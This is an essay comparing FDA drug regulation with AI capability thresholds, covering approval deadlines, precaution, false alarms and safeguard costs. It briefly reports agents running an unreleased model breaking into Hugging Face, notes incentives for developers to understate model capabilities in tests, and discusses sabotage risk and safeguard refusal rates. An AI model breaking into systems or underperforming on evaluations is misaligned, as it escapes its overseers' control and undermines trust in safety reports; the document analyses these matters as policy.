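Carpenter also rejects the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that an industry gradually gains control of the agency that regulates it. Drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA acquired, which they would have had little reason to do if the agency was working for them. But Carpenter thinks the user fees that companies have paid since 1992 make the FDA look dependent on the industry. He would keep the fees but call them a tax, and end the agreement that ties them to the agency's performance.

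Henry Miller, the former FDA doctor whose supervisor refused to sign off on insulin, reviewed Carpenter's book in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) and was not persuaded. In his experience, officials protect their reputations by avoiding wrongful approvals, as the simpler theory predicts. He added that applications had come to require more trials and more patients, and that the cost of developing a drug had risen sharply.

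But two of Miller's complaints fit Carpenter's theory better than his own. He wrote that the FDA approved a dubious female condom after the health secretary called it a "feminist product" and ruled out any delay. He also wrote that officials looked for reasons to refuse a growth hormone for cows because Vice President Al Gore opposed it. If both stories are true, officials under the same commissioner yielded to pressure in opposite directions.

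The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Regulator Status*. He complained that Carpenter avoids asking whether drug regulation is too strict or too weak, and suspected that the FDA had earned its reputation more through scientific prestige than by weighing harms and benefits well. Hanson is right that the theory doesn't show where a regulator should set the cutoff. An agency could please all its audiences and still cause many deaths if nobody speaks for the people who die.

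The theory also risks explaining too much, because whatever the FDA decides, a historian can usually find some audience that wanted it. A fair test has to identify the vocal audience first and then check which way the decisions went. Carpenter tried this in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) and found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more news coverage and when a wealthy organisation represented the patients.

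### When patients made refusal visible

Unlike Tommy's parents, people with AIDS in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. They also knew their diagnosis, and many of them lived close together in a few large cities. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones that blamed the agency for their deaths. Television crews filmed the protest, which made the deaths in Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard" visible to the public.

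Within two weeks, the FDA published rules that let companies apply for approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase II trials, without waiting for Phase III. It went further in 1992 by accepting indirect evidence of benefit for some drugs. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting partly credit patient advocates for such changes.

The protests were not the only reason the FDA sped up, though. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led a government task force on cutting regulation, had asked the agency for faster procedures two months before the demonstration. The FDA approved AZT in the same month that activists founded ACT UP, so the group's protests cannot explain that decision. The evidence for AZT was also unusually strong. In the main trial, 19 patients on a placebo died, compared with one on the drug, and any regulator might have hurried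 after seeing that result. By 1994 some of the activists had changed their minds about speed. The Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of a new AIDS drug called saquinavir before a large trial had shown what it did for patients.

The approval of eteplirsen in 2016 is a better test, because the evidence was weak and the FDA's own reviewers put their objections in writing. Eteplirsen is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Their bodies make almost none of the protein dystrophin, and the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, designed the drug to restore some of it in about 13% of patients. Its main trial had only 12 boys. To show that they were declining more slowly than usual, Sarepta compared them with untreated boys from other studies.

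In April 2016, about fifty people, many of them patients and parents, spoke at a public meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. The advisers still voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not justify even a provisional approval. Sarepta later measured dystrophin in another group of treated boys and found that the average had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. The review team wanted to refuse the drug, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, one of her senior officials, appealed to the commissioner, who let her decision stand. The drug went on sale that September.

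No one can prove that the families changed Woodcock's mind. She had her own scientific reading of the dystrophin results, and Unger reported that she was also worried about Sarepta running out of money. But all the pressure at the public meeting was for approval, and nobody came to speak for patients who might take a useless drug or for the people whose insurance premiums would help pay for it.

Duchenne families were more visible than the heart patients who waited for beta-blockers. A man who was going to have a second heart attack in 1980 did not know it, so he had no reason to write to Congress about timolol. If Carpenter is right, we should expect the FDA to be too slow with drugs that prevent common diseases, because the people who would benefit are scattered and do not know that they will need the drug. We should also expect it to be too lenient with drugs for small groups of very sick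 patients who know one another.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The user-fee law gave Carpenter another way to test his theory, because it set deadlines that made the FDA's delays immediately obvious. Missing a deadline could also cost the agency part of its income. Delay became a more visible error than a bad approval, whose harm might take years to appear and might never be traced to the drug. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, Carpenter said that a missed deadline hurts the agency's reputation more than its budget, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as the date approaches.

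The deadlines changed when approvals happened. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated that after the 1992 law, an urgent drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the estimated rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Approvals of ordinary drugs peaked in the twelfth month while that was the deadline, then in the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997.

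Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that decisions bunched before a deadline were worse. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as others to be withdrawn or given a serious new warning, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. These drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which the manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

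The FDA said it could not reproduce the result. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Woodcock added that the law required only a decision, so reviewers with doubts about a drug could always refuse it. Another senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

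Carpenter corrected his data that summer and published them with a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind a drug label can carry, but said the FDA had also missed "a whole bunch". According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

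Researchers usually express such differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 15% chance means odds of 15 to 85. On these figures, the odds ratio fell from about 5.3 to about 3.4 after the corrections. Fifteen percent of 88 is about 13 drugs, and a 5% rate would have produced four or five, so the whole dispute concerns about nine drugs in 13 years. The two sides also seem to have measured the deadlines differently, since 88 out of 314 is far short of Throckmorton's vast majority.

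The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. FDA economists disputed these results too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After making their own corrections, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

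Drugs approved near the deadline may differ from the others because easy cases finish early. A drug with excellent results and few side effects may need only a few months of review, while reviewers argue over a doubtful one until the last moment. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier even if the deadline made no one's decision worse. Carpenter's team looked for signs of this in 2008 and did not find them. Drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely, for instance, to be the first of their kind or to have been referred to outside advisers. But a reviewer may have doubts that none of these measures would reflect.

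As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, the deadlines may have done more good than harm even if they caused some bad approvals. Carpenter mainly recommended that Congress pay for more reviewers and put less emphasis on speed alone.

### How often problems appear after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as other drugs, after adjusting for other differences (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This makes it harder to blame Carpenter's result on mistakes in his data. But the study is not a fully independent test, because some of its drugs were also in Carpenter's data, and it does not show whether the deadline or the difficulty of the case caused the additional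 safety events.

Other results from the study suggest that how hard a drug is to assess matters. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, which is evidence against haste being the main problem. Reviewers seem able to recognise a straightforward drug and approve it quickly.

Drugs approved early on indirect evidence of benefit had 2.2 times as many events as others. Biologics, which are made from living cells, also did worse than ordinary drugs. Psychiatric drugs did worst of all. Janet Fricker reported for the website ecancer that 60% of them had problems, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. If pressure from desperate patients got the most dangerous drugs approved, we would expect more problems with cancer drugs, since cancer patients are among the best organised. However, doctors expect cancer drugs to be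 toxic, so the original label may already warn of harms that would prompt a new warning for an antidepressant.

Overall, 32% of the 222 drugs had at least one safety event during a typical follow-up of 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* listed 123 events: 61 black-box warnings, 59 less serious safety announcements and three withdrawals. Very few of these were serious enough to suggest that the FDA had been wrong to approve the drug, though news reports made it sound as if it had been wrong about a third of new drugs. A drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. If only a withdrawal counts as proof of a wrongful approval, the rate was a little over 1%, but that leaves out useless drugs that stayed on sale.

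The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. An official who approved a risky drug to meet a deadline might well have changed jobs by then.

### Companies choose what to submit

All these studies compare drugs that companies had decided to submit. Carpenter and Michael Ting, a political scientist at Columbia, thought this decision affected the errors as much as anything the regulator did. Even if the regulator keeps the same cutoff, the share of approvals that are wrongful depends on how many of the drugs work. The standard trial passes 2.5% of worthless drugs and 90% of good ones. If half of 1,000 drugs work, 450 good ones and about 13 worthless ones pass, so about 3% of the approvals are wrongful. If only one in ten works, 90 good ones and about 23 worthless ones pass, and 20% are wrongful.

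Companies do most of the selecting before the regulator decides anything. They had submitted to the FDA only about one in six of the 16,723 drugs in Carpenter and Ting's records that had reached human testing. Many of the others had failed or were still in trials. But Carpenter says that companies also give up on promising drugs because they expect the FDA to refuse them, and that news outlets rarely report this. Some of these drugs have in effect been wrongly refused, but they would not appear in any list of FDA decisions.

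In Carpenter and Ting's mathematical model, the company and the regulator both see the results of each trial, but only the company knows how promising the drug looked beforehand. After each trial, the company can apply for approval, run another trial or give up. The company makes money from any drug it can sell, but the regulator has a higher standard for approving one.

An example with invented numbers that fit the model shows why even a regulator that reasons perfectly makes mistakes. A promising drug starts with an expected quality of 0.30 and a poor one with 0.20, and the regulator wants at least 0.32. One successful trial raises the promising drug to 0.36 and the poor one to 0.27. The regulator wants to approve only the promising drug, but it sees just one successful trial in either case. If it always approved, every company with a poor drug would apply after one success, and if it always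 refused, it would delay all the promising drugs. Its best option is to refuse just often enough that companies with poor drugs gain nothing by applying early. It will then approve some poor drugs and refuse some promising ones.

The model predicts that the regulator will approve more bad drugs from large companies early on, and more from small companies after a long period of testing. An extra trial costs a large company less, so the regulator can refuse fewer early applications and still persuade a large company with a poor drug to keep testing. A small company that has paid for several expensive trials must believe in its drug, so the regulator trusts it more.

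Carpenter and Ting tested this on two sets of approved drugs. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they counted the lines of serious new warnings that the FDA later added to each label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether any highly developed country had withdrawn the drug, which had happened to 6.1% of them.

The data supported the prediction about long testing fairly well. Among larger companies whose drugs had spent a long time in development, the more experienced ones had fewer bad approvals in both sets. In the international data, the estimated effect was big enough to eliminate nearly all the withdrawals, which is too large to take literally. The evidence for the prediction about short testing was much weaker, and the clearest support came from only 18 drugs. Among smaller companies, size made no detectable difference, as the model had predicted.

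These results also count against the capture theory. A captured agency would presumably go easy on its biggest clients, and their drugs would turn out worse. Carpenter thinks the FDA gives some companies the benefit of the doubt, and that Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have helped it win approval for Vioxx. But a company with a good reputation has a lot to lose. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so they need the regulator to trust them the next time they apply.

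Carpenter and Ting also found some evidence that wrongful approvals became less common as reviews got faster. This finding and the deadline studies, which Carpenter also worked on, seem to conflict but could both be true. Shorter reviews might go with better decisions on average, even if drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline do worse than the rest. The evidence is limited because the measure of speed was crude and the relationship was statistically significant for only one of the two signs of a bad approval. Better tests for side effects over the same years could also explain the decline in wrongful approvals.

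### What approval needs, and what AI lacks

An agency that approved AI models would also see only what developers chose to submit, and it would be harder to tell what they had kept back. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell identified five main conditions that drug approval depends on: a product the regulator can identify, companies it knows, risks it can measure, tests it can observe and rules it can enforce. They concluded that advanced AI did not yet meet these conditions well enough, but left open whether it could later. Some of what they described has changed since.

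Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model can change after it is approved. A developer can train it further, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either may make it more dangerous. The regulator has to decide how large a change needs a new approval, and whether an incident involving one version is evidence about the others. With a drug, the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same thing.

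Carpenter and Ezell thought the leading developers were well known in 2024, and that the rising cost of training might keep their number small. They added that compliance departments make companies in regulated industries easier to observe. AI has moved somewhat in that direction, now that a dozen developers publish safety policies. But it has become easier to get a powerful model from a company outside the regulator's reach. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that was close to the best American ones.

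The hardest condition to meet is that the regulator can measure the risks. Carpenter and Ezell compare testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour with stress testing financial institutions, which works only if someone anticipates the right disaster. The stress tests used before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Developers have become better at measuring some abilities directly, as OpenAI did when it tested whether Astra could attack a hardened browser, but they still cannot say how likely someone is to use such an ability to cause harm.

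The United States and Europe have diverged on whether regulators observe AI tests. When Carpenter and Ezell were writing, an American executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Any regulator that wants to observe AI testing closely will need a large staff. For comparison, the United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

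Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement and measuring the risks the two greatest obstacles. They suggested that regulators could detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power, but worried that developers would move to countries with weaker rules. The American government's use of export controls against Anthropic's newest models in 2026 suggests that it can hold back a domestic company's model, but it has no such power over a model that people have already downloaded from abroad. The history of drug regulation offers some hope, since European countries with looser rules eventually moved towards the stricter American ones.

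One of their warnings looks more important now than it did in 2024. Unlike a failed drug on a shelf, an unreleased model can do damage if someone steals it, so they asked whether some training should need approval too. In 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, even though nobody had stolen the model. An agency that examined models only just before release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

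The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale, and drug regulation took decades to develop from there. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could improve through similar trial and error. They also warn that a severe enough AI accident could be hard to recover from, which is a reason to start with stricter rules.

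## The view that AI thresholds should accept many false alarms

Carpenter and Ezell warn that the world might not easily recover from a severe AI accident. Some people draw a stricter conclusion from this than they do, that a developer should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed danger. A harmful drug injures the people who take it, a few at a time, so doctors can count the victims and stop prescribing it. Practolol, for example, hurt about a thousand people before it left general use. A dangerous model could hurt people who have never used it, and all at once, if it helped someone release a virus or shut down a power grid.

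In the invented example of 100 new models, lowering the cutoff on the ordinary test from 50 points to 40 flags 31 more safe models and catches two more dangerous ones. Whether the lower cutoff is better depends on how much harm those two dangerous models could do and what happens to the 31 safe ones.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a society should refuse risks of ruin, whatever the benefits. By ruin they mean a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, cannot place another bet to win it back. If an action could ruin a whole society, they would require its supporters to show with near certainty that it is safe.

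Taleb and colleagues first argue that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. An action with a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin may seem reasonable each time. But someone who takes it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of ruin, and after 10,000 times the chance is 63%. Anyone who never stops will be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm as infinite, because ruin lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

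Taleb and colleagues also think that the kind of evidence drug regulators use does not help with risks of ruin. A trial measures harm by waiting for some patients to suffer it. This works for harms like heart attacks, which strike people separately, so a single day almost never accounts for 99% of a year's cases. But one pandemic or financial crash can do more harm than all the others combined, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, and evidence of ruin comes too late to act on. They conclude that people who doubt the science about a danger should be more careful, since greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely.

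Taleb and colleagues confine this reasoning to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, so it does not require a developer to hold back every model it has the slightest doubt about. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident would be local. Most capability thresholds also concern harms that the world could survive. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people but did not ruin humanity. A far deadlier engineered pandemic would come closer to ruin, and so would AI systems that people could no longer control.

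Even for those dangers, the argument about repetition leaves out how large each risk is and how it changes over time. Suppose developers release 50 powerful models a year. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is about 0.5% a year. If each has a one in 100 chance, it is about 40% a year. Either risk would eventually lead to ruin if it never fell, but a sensible government would treat them differently. Ruin is not certain if the risk falls fast enough. If every release were half as risky as the one before, starting from one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues could fairly reply that the risk from each new model is more likely to rise, because models are becoming more capable.

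Treating the harm as infinite causes a bigger problem, because there may be a chance of ruin on both sides. A model that a developer holds back might have helped scientists stop a pandemic. If any chance of ruin rules out an action, it rules out holding the model back as well as releasing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong forms of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taleb and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that nature has a very long record of survival, so we know more about the risks of leaving things as they are. That is reasonable for the first genetically modified crop, but an AI developer is usually choosing between a new model and slightly weaker ones that people already use, and neither option has a long record.

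The crops also show what the argument can lead to when nobody has to estimate a probability. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on them because the plants can spread and nearly everyone eats them. Two years later, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that these foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That finding doesn't settle the question under the ruin argument, because past safety cannot rule out ruin. But if no evidence could ever count in favour of a powerful AI model, developers would have to withhold it permanently.

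A more modest version of the argument avoids these problems. If the worst AI accident could do more harm than all the others combined, the accidents so far are a poor guide to the average harm from a missed danger, which could be many times greater than recent experience suggests. That harm would still be finite, so a developer would have to compare it with the harm from a false alarm before choosing a cutoff.

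### Making companies produce the evidence

Another argument for strict rules does not depend on catastrophe. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug regulation has been valuable partly because it created knowledge. Following the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, the institute says that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency required companies to run trials before selling them. Companies then paid for the trials, and a field of expertise grew up around them. AI companies face no such requirement, and the largest can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. The institute thinks a regulator has the most power over a company just before a product goes on sale, and much less afterwards.

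A company that expects its drug to be refused has a strong reason to run a better trial first, which is a good reply to Tabarrok's claim that refusing a drug produces no new evidence. Something similar happened with Astra, although OpenAI had set the threshold for itself. OpenAI would have had less reason to build a new benchmark and bring in experts if it had already decided to treat Astra as just another strong model.

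The institute also wants companies to prove that their products work. It says that AI policy has focused on harm, and that there is little clear evidence of the benefits that would have to outweigh that harm. Without such evidence, it is hard to judge any threshold, because a false alarm deprives people of a safe model's benefits while the model is on hold. Neither Chilson nor the supporters of precaution have estimated that loss.

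However, the AI Now Institute calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and does not say that the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks drug-style approval fits best when a company sells AI for a particular use, because a regulator can then check whether the product is safe and effective for that use. General-purpose models have too many possible uses for this, so for them the institute suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. Capability thresholds apply to these models, but they are easier to test than general safety because each concerns one specific danger.

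A strict threshold also gives companies a reason to produce evidence that understates what their models can do. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. These omissions can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged the risk to be low. A company that stood to lose a year's sales if its model scored too high might look less carefully for such mistakes.

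Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for a gate of this kind on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026. He said that drug companies have to convince the FDA before they can sell a new drug, which takes around a billion dollars of work, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. AI is increasingly helping to improve AI, and Hinton guessed that the situation could be much worse in a year or two, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

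Hinton thought AI was too useful in science, medicine and education, and too profitable, to call for its development to stop, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer account in Chinese. He had just been to a closed briefing for US senators, where he liked the idea of making developers prove that a product is safe before they sell it. Companies now tend to release a model first and fix problems as they appear.

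Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, asked what it would take to get approval under such a system. The answer matters most when the evidence is unclear. An unclear result lets a model go on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but keeps it off the market if the developer must show that it is safe. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could no longer make a strong argument from quick tests that its models posed little biological risk. A regulator who looked only at what a model could do would then have to refuse all of them. A regulator who also counted safeguards could approve many, much as the FDA eventually approved thalidomide for leprosy patients.

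### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Leading developers have already reversed the burden of proof in some of their decisions. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or give a warning well before a model was dangerous.

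The new rule had its first big effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The model knew more about chemical and biological weapons than earlier models, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it could give people with basic technical training significant help in making them. The company had not established that the model could do this, but it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, anyway. These included tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters to block conversations about making such weapons.

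OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High in biology as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level. It applied the same reasoning to hacking when it limited the use of Astra in August 2026.

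Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points, and a test measures its ability to within 10 points. A developer who waits for proof of danger acts only on scores above 70, while one who acts whenever danger cannot be ruled out starts at 50. If the test were accurate to within 2 points, they would act at 62 and 58. The second developer's rule therefore produces many false alarms when tests are imprecise, and better tests would reduce them.

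Learning whether such an alarm was false can take a long time. OpenAI settled the question about Astra in under a month because experts could watch the model break into real software. But nobody can safely test whether a novice could use a model to make a biological weapon from start to finish. Once safeguards are in place, a year without an attack might mean that the model was harmless, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried. Companies that hold back or restrict a model can therefore know as little about their mistakes as regulators who refuse a drug.

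The rule also becomes less useful as a threshold when every new model triggers it. In biology, Anthropic has in effect replaced the threshold with a permanent requirement. The current version of its policy, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to keeping ASL-3 protections or others at least as strong.

Anthropic has found a less burdensome response to doubts about another threshold, for models that can do AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it wanted. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every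 new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. If the alarm was false, the company lost only the staff time spent on the report.

### Setting the alarm below the threshold

Developers also add caution by setting the alarm below the level of danger. They test models only at intervals, so a model that passes in March might become dangerous by June after more training. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in method. If a model passed the tests, a model trained with up to six times as much effective compute was still supposed to be below the threshold.

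By October 2024, Anthropic had found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number and asked its staff for informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's abilities. It also began allowing up to six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The company gave up some protection against sudden progress in exchange for more accurate tests.

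Google DeepMind included a similar margin in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. It planned early-warning tests that would raise an alert before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking without reaching the level. The company thought a later version might reach it within months, so it sped up work on safeguards.

A margin like this guarantees some false alarms, since a model that sets off the alert is still below the threshold, but the consequences can be mild. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it set off the alert. If no later model had reached the threshold, the company would only have built some safeguards earlier than it needed to. The FDA has no equivalent response to a doubtful drug, because starting work on a warning label doesn't help patients waiting for a decision.

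### What a false alarm costs

Crossing a capability threshold usually leads to safeguards, not to a ban. Even the ruin argument allows for this, since Taleb and colleagues would accept changing an action so that it can no longer lead to ruin. Unlike a drug that the FDA has wrongly refused, a model that a developer wrongly considers dangerous may still be available to nearly all users for nearly all purposes.

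The best figures on the burden of safeguards come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested Anthropic filters that read each question and answer and block those about making weapons. With the filters, the share of requests refused in a sample of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The filters also increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. An earlier prototype was very hard for attackers to get past, but it refused too many harmless questions. Safeguards therefore also have a cutoff, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

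The filters have since become more efficient. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a newer system that refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the simpler design they compared it with. At that rate of refusal, a company handling 100 million requests a day would block 50,000 of them. Some of those would come from people trying to make a weapon, so fewer than 50,000 would be harmless.

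A false alarm doesn't have to end in a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A user whose harmless question triggers the safeguards still gets an answer, though a worse one. The difference may hardly matter for an ordinary question, but it may be the whole reason someone trying to fix a difficult security flaw uses the better model.

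Averages like one in 2,000 don't show that false alarms mainly affect a few professions. Most people never ask an AI model about viruses or software attacks, while a vaccine researcher or a hospital's security team may do so all day. Anthropic's current policy lets trusted users bypass some of the filters. This should reduce false alarms for the people they affect most, provided the company can check who those people are.

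The burden of a false alarm rises steeply at higher thresholds. Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place at "reasonable costs", but doubted that it could do the same for stronger ones. It cited a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. If a threshold required that level of security, a false alarm could stop a company's work altogether. OpenAI's response to Astra put some of its research on hold, which was already much more disruptive than adding a filter.

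The case for accepting many false alarms is therefore easiest to make at lower thresholds, where the response causes little disruption. At the highest thresholds, a missed danger would be worse, but a false alarm would also be more disruptive. A developer can defend a low cutoff for turning on a filter without defending the same cutoff for halting its research.

### A weak case for anyone else to act

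Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would influence other companies and governments as well as its own staff. It planned to use evidence that one of its models had crossed an important threshold to persuade the rest of the industry to take the same precautions. In a February 2026 post introducing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that this had mostly failed.

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model had clearly come close to a threshold but might or might not have crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such trials finish.

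In such cases Anthropic applied the safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case for taking multilateral action across the AI industry". A developer can act on a suspicion of danger when the cost is modest and falls mostly on itself. It is much harder to persuade a competitor to spend money, or a legislature to pass a law, on the basis of inconclusive tests.

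Precaution has had some influence. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks from leading developers. But these laws mostly make companies explain how they handle risk, and do not set how much evidence of danger should be enough to hold a model back.

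Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety. This account is plausible but convenient, because the company was loosening its own commitments at the time. Clearer test results would not necessarily have persuaded governments to act. Even so, the admission shows that false alarms can do harm that does not appear in any count of blocked requests. If a developer repeatedly acts on inconclusive evidence, outsiders may come to see its alarms as routine and ignore a real one.

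### Holding back when rivals are close behind

A developer that holds back a dangerous ability protects people only until somebody else provides it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best publicly available closed ones. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was about six. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was a little wider.

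If that gap holds, people may be able to download a model about as good at hacking as Astra by spring 2027 and remove any safeguards it has. Benchmarks only roughly measure the abilities a threshold covers, so the date could be earlier or later. The gap may also depend partly on what the leading companies do. If developers of open models train them on the answers of the best closed models, holding back the closed models would slow those developers down too.

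The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can find and repair many serious flaws in six months, especially if they get access to the model before attackers do. Stockpiling vaccines or building better systems to detect new diseases takes years. A short delay may therefore prevent much of the harm from a model that is good at hacking, but little of the harm from one that helps people make biological weapons, unless the delay gives governments time to restrict open models as well.

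A delay by one company can have very little effect on the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, and the decision did not bind its competitors. The estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions. Six weeks of extra security work could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the next model.

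Anthropic gave competition from other developers as a reason for rewriting its policy. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

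Any developer, even a careless one, can use the same reasoning. If every company argues that the others would carry on without it, none of them stops, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

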